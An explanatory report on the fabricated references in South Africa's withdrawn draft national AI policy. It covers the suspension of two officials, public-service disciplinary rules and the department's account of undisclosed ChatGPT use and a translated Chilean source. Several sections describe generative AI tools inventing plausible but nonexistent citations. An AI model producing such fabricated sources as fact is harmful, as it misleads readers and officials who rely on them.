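# The suspension and investigation of two South African officials over fabricated references in the draft national AI policy

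## The withdrawn AI policy and the suspension of two officials

On 30 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) announced that it had suspended two officials over its draft national AI policy, whose reference list contained at least six works that do not exist. Solly Malatsi, the department's minister, had withdrawn the draft on 26 April, sixteen days after its publication. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations were included without proper checks.

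The department did not name the two officials and had reached no conclusion about them. It had placed them on precautionary suspension, which removes employees from work while their employer investigates possible misconduct. Rapport, a Sunday newspaper, soon published two names, citing senior government sources, but according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026), it was unclear whether these were the suspended officials.

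### The draft policy

The department began work on the policy in 2024 and that year issued a framework for comment, which drew 32 submissions. The 86-page draft that followed would have set national priorities and norms for AI. It would also have created several public bodies, including an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI-driven outcomes. Malatsi told the broadcaster SABC that the policy would also have come with guidelines on the responsible use of AI, and he acknowledged the irony.

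Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, but only for public comment. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, adds that Cabinet combined that meeting with a special sitting on 1 April. The draft then appeared in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, in issue No. 54477 of 10 April, according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The public had until 10 June to respond. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, later spoke of publication in March, which fits the Cabinet approval but not the Gazette. The draft was not yet binding, and the department described it as a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure".

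### How the references came to light

The first recorded warning to the minister came from Article One, a South African public benefit organisation that promotes participatory government. Its executive director, Tyronne McCrindle, recounts in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that he first wrote to Malatsi to ask for a longer comment period, citing among other reasons the policy's technical complexity and the constitutional requirement of meaningful public participation. Days later, somebody told him that the reference list included an academic journal that does not exist. He checked the list more closely and found six sources that looked fabricated. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to a further extension, he wrote again, this time about the references. He argued that the department's failure to verify them was already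 a sign of negligence and that the public now needed extra time to check the rest of the document.

Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* dates Article One's letter about problems with the draft to 24 April. The news outlet News24 published its own investigation the next day. Its reporters had checked all 67 of the draft's references, and *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) lists five of the false references in full, with the result of each check.

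An AI hallucination is false content that a generative AI tool presents as fact. Such tools write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and citations are easy to predict because they always have the same parts: surnames, a year, a title on the right subject, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that the tools "anticipate what sources and citations would make a text appear credible". One entry in the draft credits A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh with a 2022 article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", on pages 207 to 217 of volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal exists, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, said that it had published no such article, nor anything by anyone named Burman. In guidance to its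 own researchers that cites the withdrawn policy, Stellenbosch University (2026) warns that such references are hard to spot because they are often correctly formatted. Proofreading will not catch them, so someone has to look for each cited article.

The evidence for the other four entries varies a little in strength. Louise Simpson, managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, said the journal had never published the article that the draft cites. Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief of *AI & Society*, said only that he "can't locate" the article attributed to his journal, and News24 could not find it on Google Scholar either. The evidence for the remaining two comes from the reporters' own searches, which found no trace of an *AI Policy Journal* and showed that the cited issue of the *Journal of African Law* does not contain the article. Johan Fourie, an economic historian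 at Stellenbosch University who helped with the checking, looked for three of the citations himself and concluded that they did not exist. He then put the same three to an AI tool, which gave the same answer. That adds little, because AI tools can invent references themselves, but Fourie had already reached his conclusion without it.

The articles almost certainly do not exist, but none of this proves how the entries were made. In late April, the claim that AI had invented them was an inference from their form, and Malatsi himself offered it only as the most likely explanation.

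### How many references were false

The usual count of fabricated references is six, which is a minimum. News24 wrote that at least six were made up and that it could not establish the exact number beyond doubt. McCrindle, working separately, also counted six, but neither account shows whether the two lists match.

At least six of the 67 entries, or about 9%, were false. Several of the 67 were submissions to government or other items not presented as journal articles, so the false share among journal articles alone must be higher. News24 did not report how many entries were presented as journal articles, which is the number needed to calculate that share.

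Malatsi later told Parliament that "at least up to a maximum of six references" came from AI hallucinations, iAfrica reported. His wording leaves unclear whether six is the minimum or the maximum. News24's wording is safer to follow because it came with an account of the checks behind it.

### From "minor discrepancies" to withdrawal

Before publishing, News24 asked the department whether it had used an AI tool to write the body of the draft, the citations or both, and asked for evidence that the articles existed. The department replied that it was reviewing the list, including the origin of what it called "minor referencing discrepancies". Although it had not yet established where they came from, it said these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the substance or integrity of the policy.

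The department held that position for about a day. On Saturday 25 April, Malatsi wrote on X that he had asked the director-general to investigate and to act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing (The Citizen, *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*). On Sunday evening he withdrew the draft, again on X. He said internal questions had confirmed that it contained fictitious sources. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility, contradicting his department's reply to News24 almost word for word. He promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", using the South African public service's phrase for holding staff to account for failures.

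Malatsi later told MPs that the problem had become clear to the department "more so after the News24 exposé". Before the article appeared, however, McCrindle had written to the minister about the references, and News24 had put questions to the department.

Cabinet did not approve the draft's formal withdrawal until early June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Malatsi revoked the original notice through a Gazette dated 12 June. Under the revocation notice, which ITWeb quotes, the withdrawal took effect on the day of publication. The original comment period had ended two days earlier. At the end of October, Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public would not see a new draft until Cabinet had approved it for comment, which was not due before March 2027.

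### Who does what in the department

The minister is the political head of a South African national department. He sits in Cabinet, answers to Parliament and publishes draft policies in his own name; the notice withdrawing the draft AI policy begins "I, Solly Malatsi". The director-general, here Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, is the civil servant who runs the department. Under her, deputy director-generals each run a branch, and the chief directors and directors below them run the units where most of the drafting happens. A policy therefore passes through several levels of officials before the minister takes it to Cabinet.

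The suspensions followed the same chain of command. Malatsi instructed Jordan-Dyani to investigate, and she announced the result. He declined to say in interviews whether anyone would lose their job, explaining that he did not want to influence the outcome of the investigation. This arrangement kept a politician out of a staff matter, but it also left the head of the department in charge of investigating work done under her.

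### The suspensions and their date

On 28 April Malatsi wrote to Khusela Sangoni, who chairs Parliament's portfolio committee on communications and digital technologies, which oversees the department. He named the fictitious references as the reason for the withdrawal, said he had ordered a full investigation, and asked to appear before the committee once the investigation and a corrective plan were complete (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). The timing was politically significant. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance and Sangoni to the African National Congress (ANC), both of which hold seats in Cabinet. The ANC's study group on communications publicly called for the minister to appear before the committee as soon as possible, and the department stressed that he had sent Sangoni his letter before that call.

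The suspensions came two days later. Jordan-Dyani said in a statement that "irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the integrity of the policy document and prompted an internal review. She called the suspensions an "initial step", said the matter was still under investigation, and promised to report the outcome.

She issued the statement on Thursday 30 April, and the suspensions took effect immediately. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) quoted the statement in an article time-stamped 21:29 that day. Moyo's report, dated 1 May, says it was issued "yesterday", and MyBroadband also gives 30 April. TechCentral (2026) placed it "over the weekend", which would mean 2 or 3 May, but may have picked the statement up late.

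The DCDT and the Department of Home Affairs made their announcements on the same Thursday. Home Affairs had suspended one official over invented references in a white paper and said a second suspension would follow. TechCentral dates the DCDT's action two or three days later, a difference that matters mainly because it puts the DCDT after Home Affairs.

Malatsi had asked to see the committee after the investigation was over, but the committee called the department in sooner. Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from the resulting hearing on 26 May 2026. The hearing was held online, according to the notice from the Parliament of South Africa (2026). Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that Sangoni and her colleagues questioned Malatsi, Jordan-Dyani and Jeanette Morwane, the acting chief director for emerging technologies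 and digital innovations.

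## What precautionary suspension means and how the case proceeded

An employee on precautionary suspension keeps their job and full salary, and no one has yet decided whether they did anything wrong. When MPs asked for more information about the two officials at the hearing on 26 May, Jordan-Dyani answered that the suspensions carried no presumption of guilt and that the investigation should finish first, ITWeb reported.

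In the South African public service, "suspension" can also be a punishment. If the chairperson of a disciplinary hearing finds an official guilty, the chairperson can impose sanctions including dismissal and suspension without pay for up to three months. A precautionary transfer is closer to what happened at the DCDT, because it also comes before any finding and does not affect pay, but the official works in another post instead of staying at home. In the passages of her 30 April statement that Moyo quotes, Jordan-Dyani gave no reason for choosing suspension over a transfer.

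### The rules on suspension

Disciplinary rules in national departments differ by rank. Most staff fall under Resolution 1 of 2003 of the Public Service Co-ordinating Bargaining Council (PSCBC), a disciplinary code that the state negotiated with the public service unions. Directors and everyone above them belong to the Senior Management Service (SMS), and chapter 7 of the *SMS Handbook* (2003) covers their discipline. The chapter adopts the parts of the resolution that its drafters thought suitable for senior managers. Regulation 92, in Acts Online's *Public Service Regulations, 2016* (2016), allows the minister for the public service to issue such procedures.

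Both texts are more than twenty years old, but the *Public Service Handbook* (2024) lists them among the rules that applied on 1 April 2024, two years before the suspensions. The handbook comes from the Department of Public Service and Administration (DPSA), which sets staff rules for the whole government.

The DCDT did not disclose the ranks of the two officials, so it is uncertain which text governs their cases. Both texts have the same grounds for suspension and the same pay, but they differ on the time limit and the right of appeal.

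Under chapter 7, an employer may suspend a senior manager only if the manager is accused of a serious offence and the employer believes that the manager's presence at work might jeopardise the investigation or endanger people or state property. "Employer" means the head of the department or someone the head designates, so the decision belonged to Jordan-Dyani, not Malatsi. If the director-general herself were under suspicion, the minister would act as the employer.

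Jordan-Dyani said publicly that irresponsible use of AI tools had compromised the policy. That bears on the seriousness of the allegation but does not explain why the two officials had to stay away from the office. The evidence would presumably include drafts, emails and records of AI use that they could have reached from their desks. The department may have wanted to prevent this, but it has not publicly given that reason.

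The suspension must be on full pay. Chapter 7 describes it as a precaution that "does not constitute a judgement", and stopping an official's salary would be hard to reconcile with that description.

An employer must hold a disciplinary hearing within 60 days of suspending a senior manager. Resolution 1 is slightly stricter for other staff, giving the employer a month or 60 days, depending on the complexity of the matter and the length of the investigation. Under either text, the chairperson of the hearing decides on any postponement, and neither a director-general nor a minister can extend the deadline. On the plain wording, a department that is not ready by day 60 should still convene the hearing, if only to ask the chairperson to postpone it.

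### What general labour law adds

The Labour Relations Act of 1995 applies to both public and private employers. Section 186(2)(b) includes the "unfair suspension of an employee" in its definition of an unfair labour practice, so a suspended employee can challenge the suspension before the disciplinary case ends. Chapter 7 expressly preserves this option for senior managers.

The Act does not set a number of days. *Suspension of an employee pending a disciplinary process*, a note by Workman-Davies and Abdool Sattar from the law firm Werksmans, says the general standard is only that a suspension be "fair", with no minimum or maximum period for the investigation or the disciplinary enquiry. The 60-day limit therefore comes from the public service's own rules, and a private company in the DCDT's position would have had no such deadline under the Act.

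An employer does not have to hear an employee before a precautionary suspension. This was in dispute until February 2019, when the Constitutional Court decided *Long v South African Breweries*. The brewery had suspended a district manager on full pay after a fatal accident involving a company vehicle, and it later dismissed him. He argued that the company should have let him make representations before suspending him. The court disagreed, holding that fairness depends on whether the employer had a fair reason to suspend, which can be an investigation, and on whether the suspension harmed the employee. Full pay will generally reduce that harm.

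Chapter 7 also does not require a department to hear the official before suspending them. The press reported that the two men named by Rapport had until 29 April to explain themselves, but under *Long* a department does not have to set such a deadline before it suspends. The employee has the right to answer the charges later, at the disciplinary hearing.

### From internal review to appeal

By 26 May the DCDT's disciplinary process was somewhere between investigation and hearing. Moonstone gives the fullest account of what Jordan-Dyani told the committee about the process, and the table compares that account with the usual order of a case.

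| Stage | Position on 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal review | Under way before the suspensions of 30 April |
| Precautionary suspension | In force for two officials |
| Formal investigation | In its final stages, with an investigating officer in place |
| Charges | None made public |
| Disciplinary hearing | Chairpersons in place; hearings expected within weeks |
| Finding and sanction | None reported |
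| Appeal or outside dispute | None reported |

Before the investigation had ended, the department had chosen chairpersons and was expecting hearings, which suggests that it already thought there was a case to answer. The strength of that case is for the chairperson to decide after hearing both sides. Jordan-Dyani also told the committee that the department did not want a "punitive process". Under Chapter 7, discipline should likewise correct conduct rather than punish it, although the chapter also allows dismissal.

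According to ITWeb, several MPs complained that the presentation was too brief and focused on remedies rather than on what had happened, and some feared that the two officials would become scapegoats. Jordan-Dyani replied that public service rules and labour law limited what she could disclose, and that the department wanted a fair procedure. Her position has some merit, because a detailed public account from the head of the department a few weeks before a hearing could give the officials grounds to say that she had prejudged them.

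The next step after the investigation is a written notice of the hearing. Under chapter 7, a senior manager must receive the notice at least five working days before the hearing, and it must set out the allegations and the main evidence. The hearing must take place within ten working days of the notice's delivery. The notice would specify exactly what the department accuses each official of having done, which its public statements leave unclear.

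Chapter 7 ends with a list of 31 kinds of misconduct, from sleeping on duty to fraud. The list dates from 2003 and has no entry for AI. Several entries are broad enough to cover careless drafting, including prejudicing the efficiency of a department and performing "poorly or inadequately for reasons other than incapacity". Others, such as giving false statements in the course of duty, would be much more serious and probably harder to prove against someone who did not know that the references were false. Management may also discipline an official for conduct not on the list if the official knew, or ought to have known, that it was a ground for discipline. If an official used an AI tool without disclosing it, whether that condition was met could become the main point in dispute.

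The seriousness of the conduct also matters, because supervisors deal with minor misconduct through counselling or a warning, without a hearing. To judge seriousness, management must consider the effect on the public service and the public, the official's responsibilities, and the circumstances. The withdrawal of a national policy weighs heavily under the first factor. The weight of the other two depends on who was supposed to do what with the reference list, which the department had not explained.

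The hearing resembles a small trial although, according to chapter 7, disciplinary proceedings do not imitate a court. The employer appoints the chairperson, from inside or outside the public service. A representative of the employer presents the evidence, and the official may question the employer's witnesses and call others. A colleague or a trade union representative may speak for the official. Lawyers may not appear for either side unless the official is one. If the official stays away without a valid reason, the hearing can go ahead.

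The two sides can also agree to have an arbitrator from the relevant bargaining council chair the hearing. The department then pays for the arbitrator, both sides may use lawyers, and the decision is final, subject only to review by the Labour Court. This would have been one way for the DCDT to make the hearing more independent of its own management. It is not publicly known whether the department offered it.

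A chairperson who finds misconduct must give reasons and hear mitigating circumstances before choosing a sanction. The outcome is due within five working days of the end of the enquiry. Sanctions range from counselling and written warnings to unpaid suspension, demotion and dismissal, and the chairperson may combine the lesser ones. The chairperson may impose unpaid suspension or demotion only as an alternative to dismissal, and only if the official agrees.

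Senior officials suspended over a public scandal are not always dismissed. The national Department of Health suspended officials after investigations into a R150 million communications contract irregularly awarded to a company called Digital Vibes. SAnews reported that after a disciplinary hearing, a deputy director-general and the department's head of communications each dropped one salary level and received a final written warning. That case involved a large sum of public money, so it is a poor guide to the likely sanction for false references.

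The right of appeal again depends on rank. Staff under Resolution 1 can appeal internally, to the minister or someone the minister appoints. Chapter 7 has no internal appeal, so a senior manager who disputes the result has to use the Labour Relations Act's dispute procedures. An appeal by an ordinary DCDT employee could therefore bring the case back to Malatsi, who had already called publicly for consequences. That would be a reason for him to appoint someone else to hear it.

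### When the 60 days ended

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the department intended to finish the process within 60 days, in line with public service requirements. In Moonstone's account, she did not say when the 60 days started. Sixty calendar days ended on Monday 29 June 2026 if counted from the suspensions on 30 April, or on Saturday 25 July if counted from her appearance before the committee.

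The rules support 29 June as the deadline for a hearing. The suspension creates the duty to hold one, so the 60-day period runs from the suspension, and a briefing to Parliament doesn't change it. By 26 May the department had 34 days left. Hearings "within weeks" would just about have met the deadline, as long as the notices went out by 22 June to leave five working days before it.

The "60 days" are better read as calendar days, because Chapter 7 uses "working days" for the notice period, the date of the hearing and the announcement of the result, but plain "days" for the limit on suspension. Even if the limit were counted in working days, excluding the public holidays of 1 May and 16 June, the period would have ended on 27 July. If either official was below the rank of director and the matter counted as simple, the one-month limit in Resolution 1 would have expired at the end of May, before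 the hearings Jordan-Dyani was expecting.

Her stated aim of concluding the process also went further than Chapter 7, which requires the department to hold a hearing within 60 days. The department could have missed her target and still complied with the rule, for instance if the hearing opened in June and the chairperson then postponed it.

### What happens when the limit passes

Chapter 7 does not specify what happens to a suspension if no hearing has been held by day 60. Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, provides one example of how a government has handled this. Goba (2026), in *Three suspended Gauteng senior officials reinstated following 60-day deadline*, reports that three senior provincial officials returned to work in early February 2026. Elijah Mhlangu, a provincial spokesperson, said that employees on precautionary suspension must be allowed to return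 after 60 days if the employer has not taken disciplinary action against them.

Their return did not clear them, and Mhlangu said that the disciplinary processes would continue separately. The province had suspended the head of its health department after what Goba describes as a failed lifestyle audit, and it moved that official to a senior post in another department. Mhlangu said that a different role reduces the risk of interference with the investigation. In effect, the province replaced the suspension with something close to a precautionary transfer. The 60-day limit in chapter 7 also covers transfers, so moving an official ought not to give the employer another 60 days.

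If the DCDT had followed Gauteng's approach and no hearing had opened by 29 June, the two officials would have been due back at work the next day, perhaps in different posts and with the case against them still pending.

The process often takes longer than that, as it did in Gauteng. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the province's Department of Social Development suspended 13 officials on full pay in what it called a crackdown on corruption. According to GroundUp's *Social development scandal* (2024), ten of them returned only at the end of July 2024 and the other three later still. Even the last of the ten to be suspended had spent about six months at home, roughly three times the limit. The department had charged all 13, but none had faced a hearing. A source in the department told GroundUp that they still could.

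The chairperson's power to postpone can make a case last much longer. One employee was suspended on full pay from 13 October 2020 to 27 September 2023, according to a reply to a parliamentary question published by the monitoring site People's Assembly. The suspension lasted 1,079 days, almost 18 times the standard period. The director-general imposed it, and the chairperson extended it under the same paragraph of the code that sets the 60-day limit. The allegations included insolence and gross insubordination, which would not obviously require three years of forensic work. The code therefore sets a firm deadline for starting a hearing but does little to limit how long the hearing can take.

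The government has long known about the problem. DPSA's *Report regarding suspensions on full pay within the Public Service* (2012) cites a 2010 study that found departments were not finishing disciplinary cases within the prescribed 60 days, or 90 days where the employee appealed. *More than 4 000 public servants face disciplinary delays exceeding 18 months* (Mashilo, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that a parliamentary committee had urged departments to speed up. The headline figure covers disciplinary cases in general, and many of those employees may have been at work throughout.

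### The last reported status

The latest dated account of the DCDT case, ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (15 June 2026), describes the investigation as "still underway", with two officials on precautionary suspension "so far". The same sentence appears in ITWeb's report of the 26 May hearing, so it may only repeat what the department told MPs then. The last status that can be firmly attributed to the department is therefore from 26 May.

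On 9 June, Mzekandaba (2026), in *Comms department gets full complement of DDGs*, reported the department's list of its six permanent deputy directors-general. The list includes Mlindi Mashologu, one of the two men whom Rapport had named, though the department had not confirmed that he was one of the suspended officials. His inclusion does not show whether he had been suspended or, if so, whether he had returned to work, because an official on precautionary suspension keeps his post and full pay.

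Later coverage turned to the replacement policy. In September, for instance, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that Malatsi had committed to putting a new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. Neither the department nor the press appears to have reported a hearing, a finding, a sanction or a return to work by early December 2026, seven months after the suspensions and more than five months after the 60 days ran out. The department had promised on 30 April to communicate the outcome, and on 26 May Jordan-Dyani promised the committee updates once the processes concluded.

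The lack of public information does not indicate any particular outcome. The officials may have returned to work when the suspension limit passed, as the three in Gauteng did. A chairperson may have opened the hearings and postponed them. The cases may also have ended, with or without a finding of misconduct, and the department may have kept the result confidential as a staff matter.

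## What the department meant by irresponsible use of AI tools

In her 30 April statement, Jordan-Dyani said that "the irresponsible use of AI tools compromised the integrity of the policy document." She did not name a tool or describe what anyone had done with it. In the next sentence Moyo quotes, she said this had prompted an internal review "to determine the facts", so she announced the cause while the department was still establishing what had happened. Officials can also use AI tools responsibly, so the accusation depends on what made this use irresponsible. The department took almost four weeks to explain that, and its explanation was incomplete.

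### How the explanation developed

On 26 April, Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation" for the fabricated references, SAnews reported. Two days later he wrote to Sangoni about officials who might be found to have failed in their duties. By 30 April, Jordan-Dyani was presenting the role of AI as a fact, though she was less specific than Malatsi about the mistake. The department may have learned something from its staff in those four days, but she did not say what.

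Malatsi returned to the subject on 12 May in his budget vote speech, in which a minister presents a department's plans and spending to Parliament. He said in the speech, *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, that generative AI (tools that produce new text or images) "was used irresponsibly" while the department was preparing the policy. This limited the problem to the use of generative AI in drafting, but he still did not describe what was done.

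Others made broader accusations. Molefe (2026) reports in *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight* that in the same debate the MP Malebo Kobe called the draft "carelessly stitched together by a chatbot". The South African Parliament's notice for the 26 May hearing referred to allegations that parts of the draft contained AI-generated content. Both go further than the department did, because a policy with a false reference list can still have been written by people.

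Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC member of the committee, asked at the hearing whether officials had used AI at any stage and, if so, whether a human had overseen it. Malatsi replied that there had been no "red flags" about undeclared AI use in the substance of the document, ITWeb reported. The ministry had not noticed the false references either, so his answer doesn't settle whether an AI tool wrote any of the policy's text.

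At the hearing, Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani came close to defining irresponsible use. Moonstone reported that they told MPs they objected to the combination of staff using AI without saying so and the department publishing the draft without verifying its sources. The Citizen also quoted Malatsi as referring to "the overlap in oversight and the irresponsible use of generative AI". The 30 April statement had mentioned only the use of AI.

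### Use, disclosure, verification and invention

"Irresponsible use" could cover using an AI tool, failing to tell colleagues about it, failing to check what it produced, or knowingly inventing a source. An official could have done any one of these without the others, and they differ greatly in seriousness.

Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani both told the committee that the department was not alleging that using AI was misconduct, and Malatsi said there was nothing inherently wrong with it. Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe party, agreed when he questioned them. By the department's account, then, an official who asked a chatbot to correct a paragraph's grammar, told a manager and checked the result would have done nothing wrong.

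The department did allege a failure to disclose the use of AI. Malatsi told MPs that nobody had informed the ministry of any reliance on AI, and according to Moonstone, he suggested that this omission had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. That is only partly convincing, because six false references would have embarrassed the government even if their author had told a manager about the AI tool, unless the manager had then checked the list. Disclosure helps mainly by giving someone a reason to check. Malatsi also said that people may fail to disclose "intentionally or unintentionally", which does not amount to accusing the two officials of hiding anything.

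From the beginning, the department gave failure to verify the references as part of its explanation. This allegation singles out the two officials less clearly, because Malatsi accepted some of the blame. He told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and called this an oversight on his part. He was still making the point in September, when Whitehead (2026) used his words as the title *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

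In their reported statements, neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani accused anyone of knowingly inventing a source. Malatsi came closest when he complained that nobody had flagged the references as unverified, although drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer to that effect. If an official had looked for an article, failed to find it and left it in the list without a note, that would have been worse than forgetting to look, but Malatsi did not say this had happened. If either official had known that a source was false, the case would concern dishonesty as well as careless work, and the department would need evidence of what that person knew.

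### The acknowledgement about ChatGPT

The only reported admission in the case concerns OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. According to Moonstone, Jordan-Dyani, the head of the department, told the committee that the two suspended officials had acknowledged its use in editing the document and that nobody had disclosed this during drafting. The admission is therefore second-hand. ITWeb attributes the information to the department's internal discussions with "the officials", without specifying that these were the two under suspension.

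Neither report identifies who used ChatGPT. The two officials may have used it themselves or confirmed that a colleague did. It is also unclear when they acknowledged its use, so Jordan-Dyani may not have had this information when she issued her statement on 30 April.

Some kinds of "editing" are much more likely than others to produce a false reference. If someone asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a paragraph, it would have been unlikely to add a source. If someone asked it to format the whole reference list consistently, it might have filled in a missing volume or page number with a plausible guess. The risk would have been greatest if someone asked it to find academic support for claims that had none. People might describe all of these as editing, so the acknowledgement is not an admission that ChatGPT generated the references.

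A Reuters report carried by TechCentral (2026) connects AI to the references more directly. It says Malatsi acknowledged a lack of disclosure around AI use "in compiling the references", but those words are Reuters's paraphrase. In the longer answer that ITWeb quotes, he complained separately that nobody had indicated whether the drafters relied on AI and that nobody had flagged the unverified references. Reuters may have combined the two complaints. Moonstone and ITWeb both connect ChatGPT with the editing of the document, so the link to editing has better support than the link to the references.

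### The document from Chile

Jordan-Dyani's account of where the references came from centred on a document from Chile rather than on ChatGPT. She told the committee that someone had shared the document with the officials, who had to translate it from Spanish into English. Moonstone quoted her as calling it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references". The department had used the document for context while developing the policy.

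Sangoni then asked whether the fictitious references in South Africa's policy had come from the Chilean document. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said this was still being investigated. But she also told MPs, according to ITWeb, that the department had been able to "locate and pinpoint" where the references came from. These answers are hard to reconcile. She may have wanted to avoid prejudging the disciplinary hearings, or the department may have known that the Chilean document was involved without knowing exactly how.

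The reports of the hearing do not give the document's title or author, or say who passed it to the officials. They also do not say whether it was a Chilean government publication, which officials might reasonably have trusted more than an unsigned paper.

Two of the false entries that News24 identified give further reason to doubt that the references were simply carried over from the Chilean document. One is titled "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" and credited to the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, and the other cites the *Journal of African Law*. A Chilean document in Spanish would not normally need sources like these, though it might have cited them if it compared AI policy in several countries. Otherwise, the entries more likely arose after somebody began adapting the material for South Africa.

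An AI tool could have done the adapting. If an official gave ChatGPT a translated passage with its Chilean citations and asked for a South African version, the tool might have replaced the citations with invented ones that sounded South African. The Chilean document would then be the starting point for the references, as Jordan-Dyani said, but the false titles would have come from ChatGPT. This is speculation, and no one from the department is reported to have described such a step.

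### Tracing the false references

A false reference could have entered in the Chilean document, during translation or during editing. If the document's writers had used an AI tool without checking its output, the error would have existed before any South African official saw the document.

Translation can also make a genuine source look fictitious. If someone translates the title of a real Spanish article into English, a search for the English title may find nothing. That could explain some untraceable entries, but not the article credited to the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, which the journal's managing editor disowned. A generative AI tool might also change or complete a citation while translating the text around it. It is not publicly known whether the officials translated the document themselves, hired a translator or used software.

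Investigators could narrow this down by checking whether each false entry first appears in the Spanish original, the English translation or a particular draft of the policy.

| First appearance of the entry | Likely origin | Consequence for the case |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish original | The Chilean document | The drafters copied an existing error without checking it |
| English translation | The translation | The method of translation and the translator's identity become important |
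| Draft saved after the ChatGPT edit | Probably the edit | The undisclosed use of ChatGPT is closely tied to the false entry |
| Draft saved before the ChatGPT edit, but in neither version of the Chilean document | Another tool, source or person | Neither of the explanations given to MPs is enough |

They would have to do this for each of the six false entries, because the entries may have different origins. The list has only 67 references, so the comparison should not take long if the department kept its drafts. The ChatGPT conversations would be even better evidence, if the person who used it had not deleted them, because they would contain the requests and the tool's replies.

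The Citizen reported that the department also assigned its new panel of outside experts to authenticate all the references. The panel can check whether an article exists by looking for it in the journal, but it would need the earlier drafts to learn how a false reference got into the policy.

### The argument for misconduct

To show that either official committed misconduct, the department would need to establish that the official had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The strength of the argument depends on whether the duty was to disclose the use of AI or to verify the references.

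#### Whether there was a duty

A duty to verify references is easy to defend without any rule about AI, because people who put an article in a reference list are telling readers that it exists. The disciplinary code for senior managers already covers poor performance in general terms. It remains uncertain which official had the job of checking this list.

A duty to disclose the use of AI is harder to establish, because it depends more on what the department had told its staff. At the hearing, Nchabeleng asked what guidelines the department had for using AI. Malatsi did not name any in the reply ITWeb quotes. He said it was "incumbent" on people to disclose their use of AI, and that the department had fallen short on internal processes for authentication and verification.

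Other statements also suggest that the department had no written rule when officials prepared the draft:

- Malatsi said on 12 May that the department "will be enforcing" an internal policy on responsible AI use. Two weeks later The Citizen reported that the department had imposed one, while Moonstone described a framework still in development. On either account, the department presented it as a response to the failure.
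- Jordan-Dyani told the committee that government could not treat AI as an informal drafting tool and rely on people to say when they had used it. She added that the withdrawn policy was itself meant to provide the umbrella framework for such questions.
- Leon Schreiber, the home affairs minister, said that ministers from the Democratic Alliance, Malatsi's party, would make their departments "urgently implement AI verification" when approving policy documents, Daily Investor reported. This suggests that such checks were not yet standard in those departments.

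Probably no specific written rule on AI disclosure bound DCDT staff before April 2026, but this evidence is indirect and falls well short of proving it. MPs had asked about guidelines, and the department was defending the suspension of two people for using AI irresponsibly, so it had a strong reason to cite any written rule they had broken. However, the minister may have overlooked an internal circular when answering questions in the hearing, or the DPSA could have issued guidance for the whole public service that nobody mentioned.

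The lack of a written rule would not end the case. Moonstone reports that the department intended to "formalise" its expectations about disclosure, which could mean that they already existed informally. The disclaimers that Malatsi mentioned might help the department. If its drafts regularly carried notes about unverified references, that would be evidence of an established practice. That practice would support a duty to flag doubtful sources, but not necessarily a duty to report every use of ChatGPT.

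#### Whether the officials should have known

The officials were working on a national AI policy, so they could hardly claim not to know that chatbots invent sources. They had more reason than most civil servants to check anything that came from ChatGPT.

Staff can know that an AI tool makes mistakes without knowing that their employer requires them to report using it. If colleagues across the department used ChatGPT for editing without telling anyone, and managers accepted this, the two officials could argue that they had no reason to think disclosure was compulsory. Malatsi's admission that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge" would support that argument. Nobody has publicly reported how common such use was.

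The Chilean document could help them too. If they copied the references from what looked like a reliable publication, they might not have suspected that AI was involved, so their knowledge of AI's faults would be less relevant. They would still have cited articles without looking them up.

#### Whether they breached it

As evidence on disclosure, the department has the acknowledgement that Jordan-Dyani described. It would still have to show that each official either used ChatGPT or knew of its use and had a responsibility to report it. Their joint acknowledgement, as reported, does not establish this for either official individually.

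The false entries in the published draft prove that nobody checked the reference list properly, but not who was at fault. Malatsi's promise of consequences covered both "drafting and quality assurance", which suggests at least two kinds of work. The department has not said which the suspended officials did, and one may have compiled the references while the other was supposed to check them.

#### Whether the breach caused the harm

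The department's two factual claims are hardest to reconcile on causation. If the ChatGPT edit introduced the false references, the undisclosed use of AI is directly connected to the withdrawal of the policy. If the references were already in the Chilean document, failing to disclose the edit only deprived the department of a possible warning.

Even that warning might have achieved little. Malatsi told the committee that the department had no adequate process for authenticating AI-assisted work. A manager who learned that ChatGPT had been used might have checked the references, but no established procedure would have ensured it. The department would have to argue that disclosure would probably have led to a check anyway.

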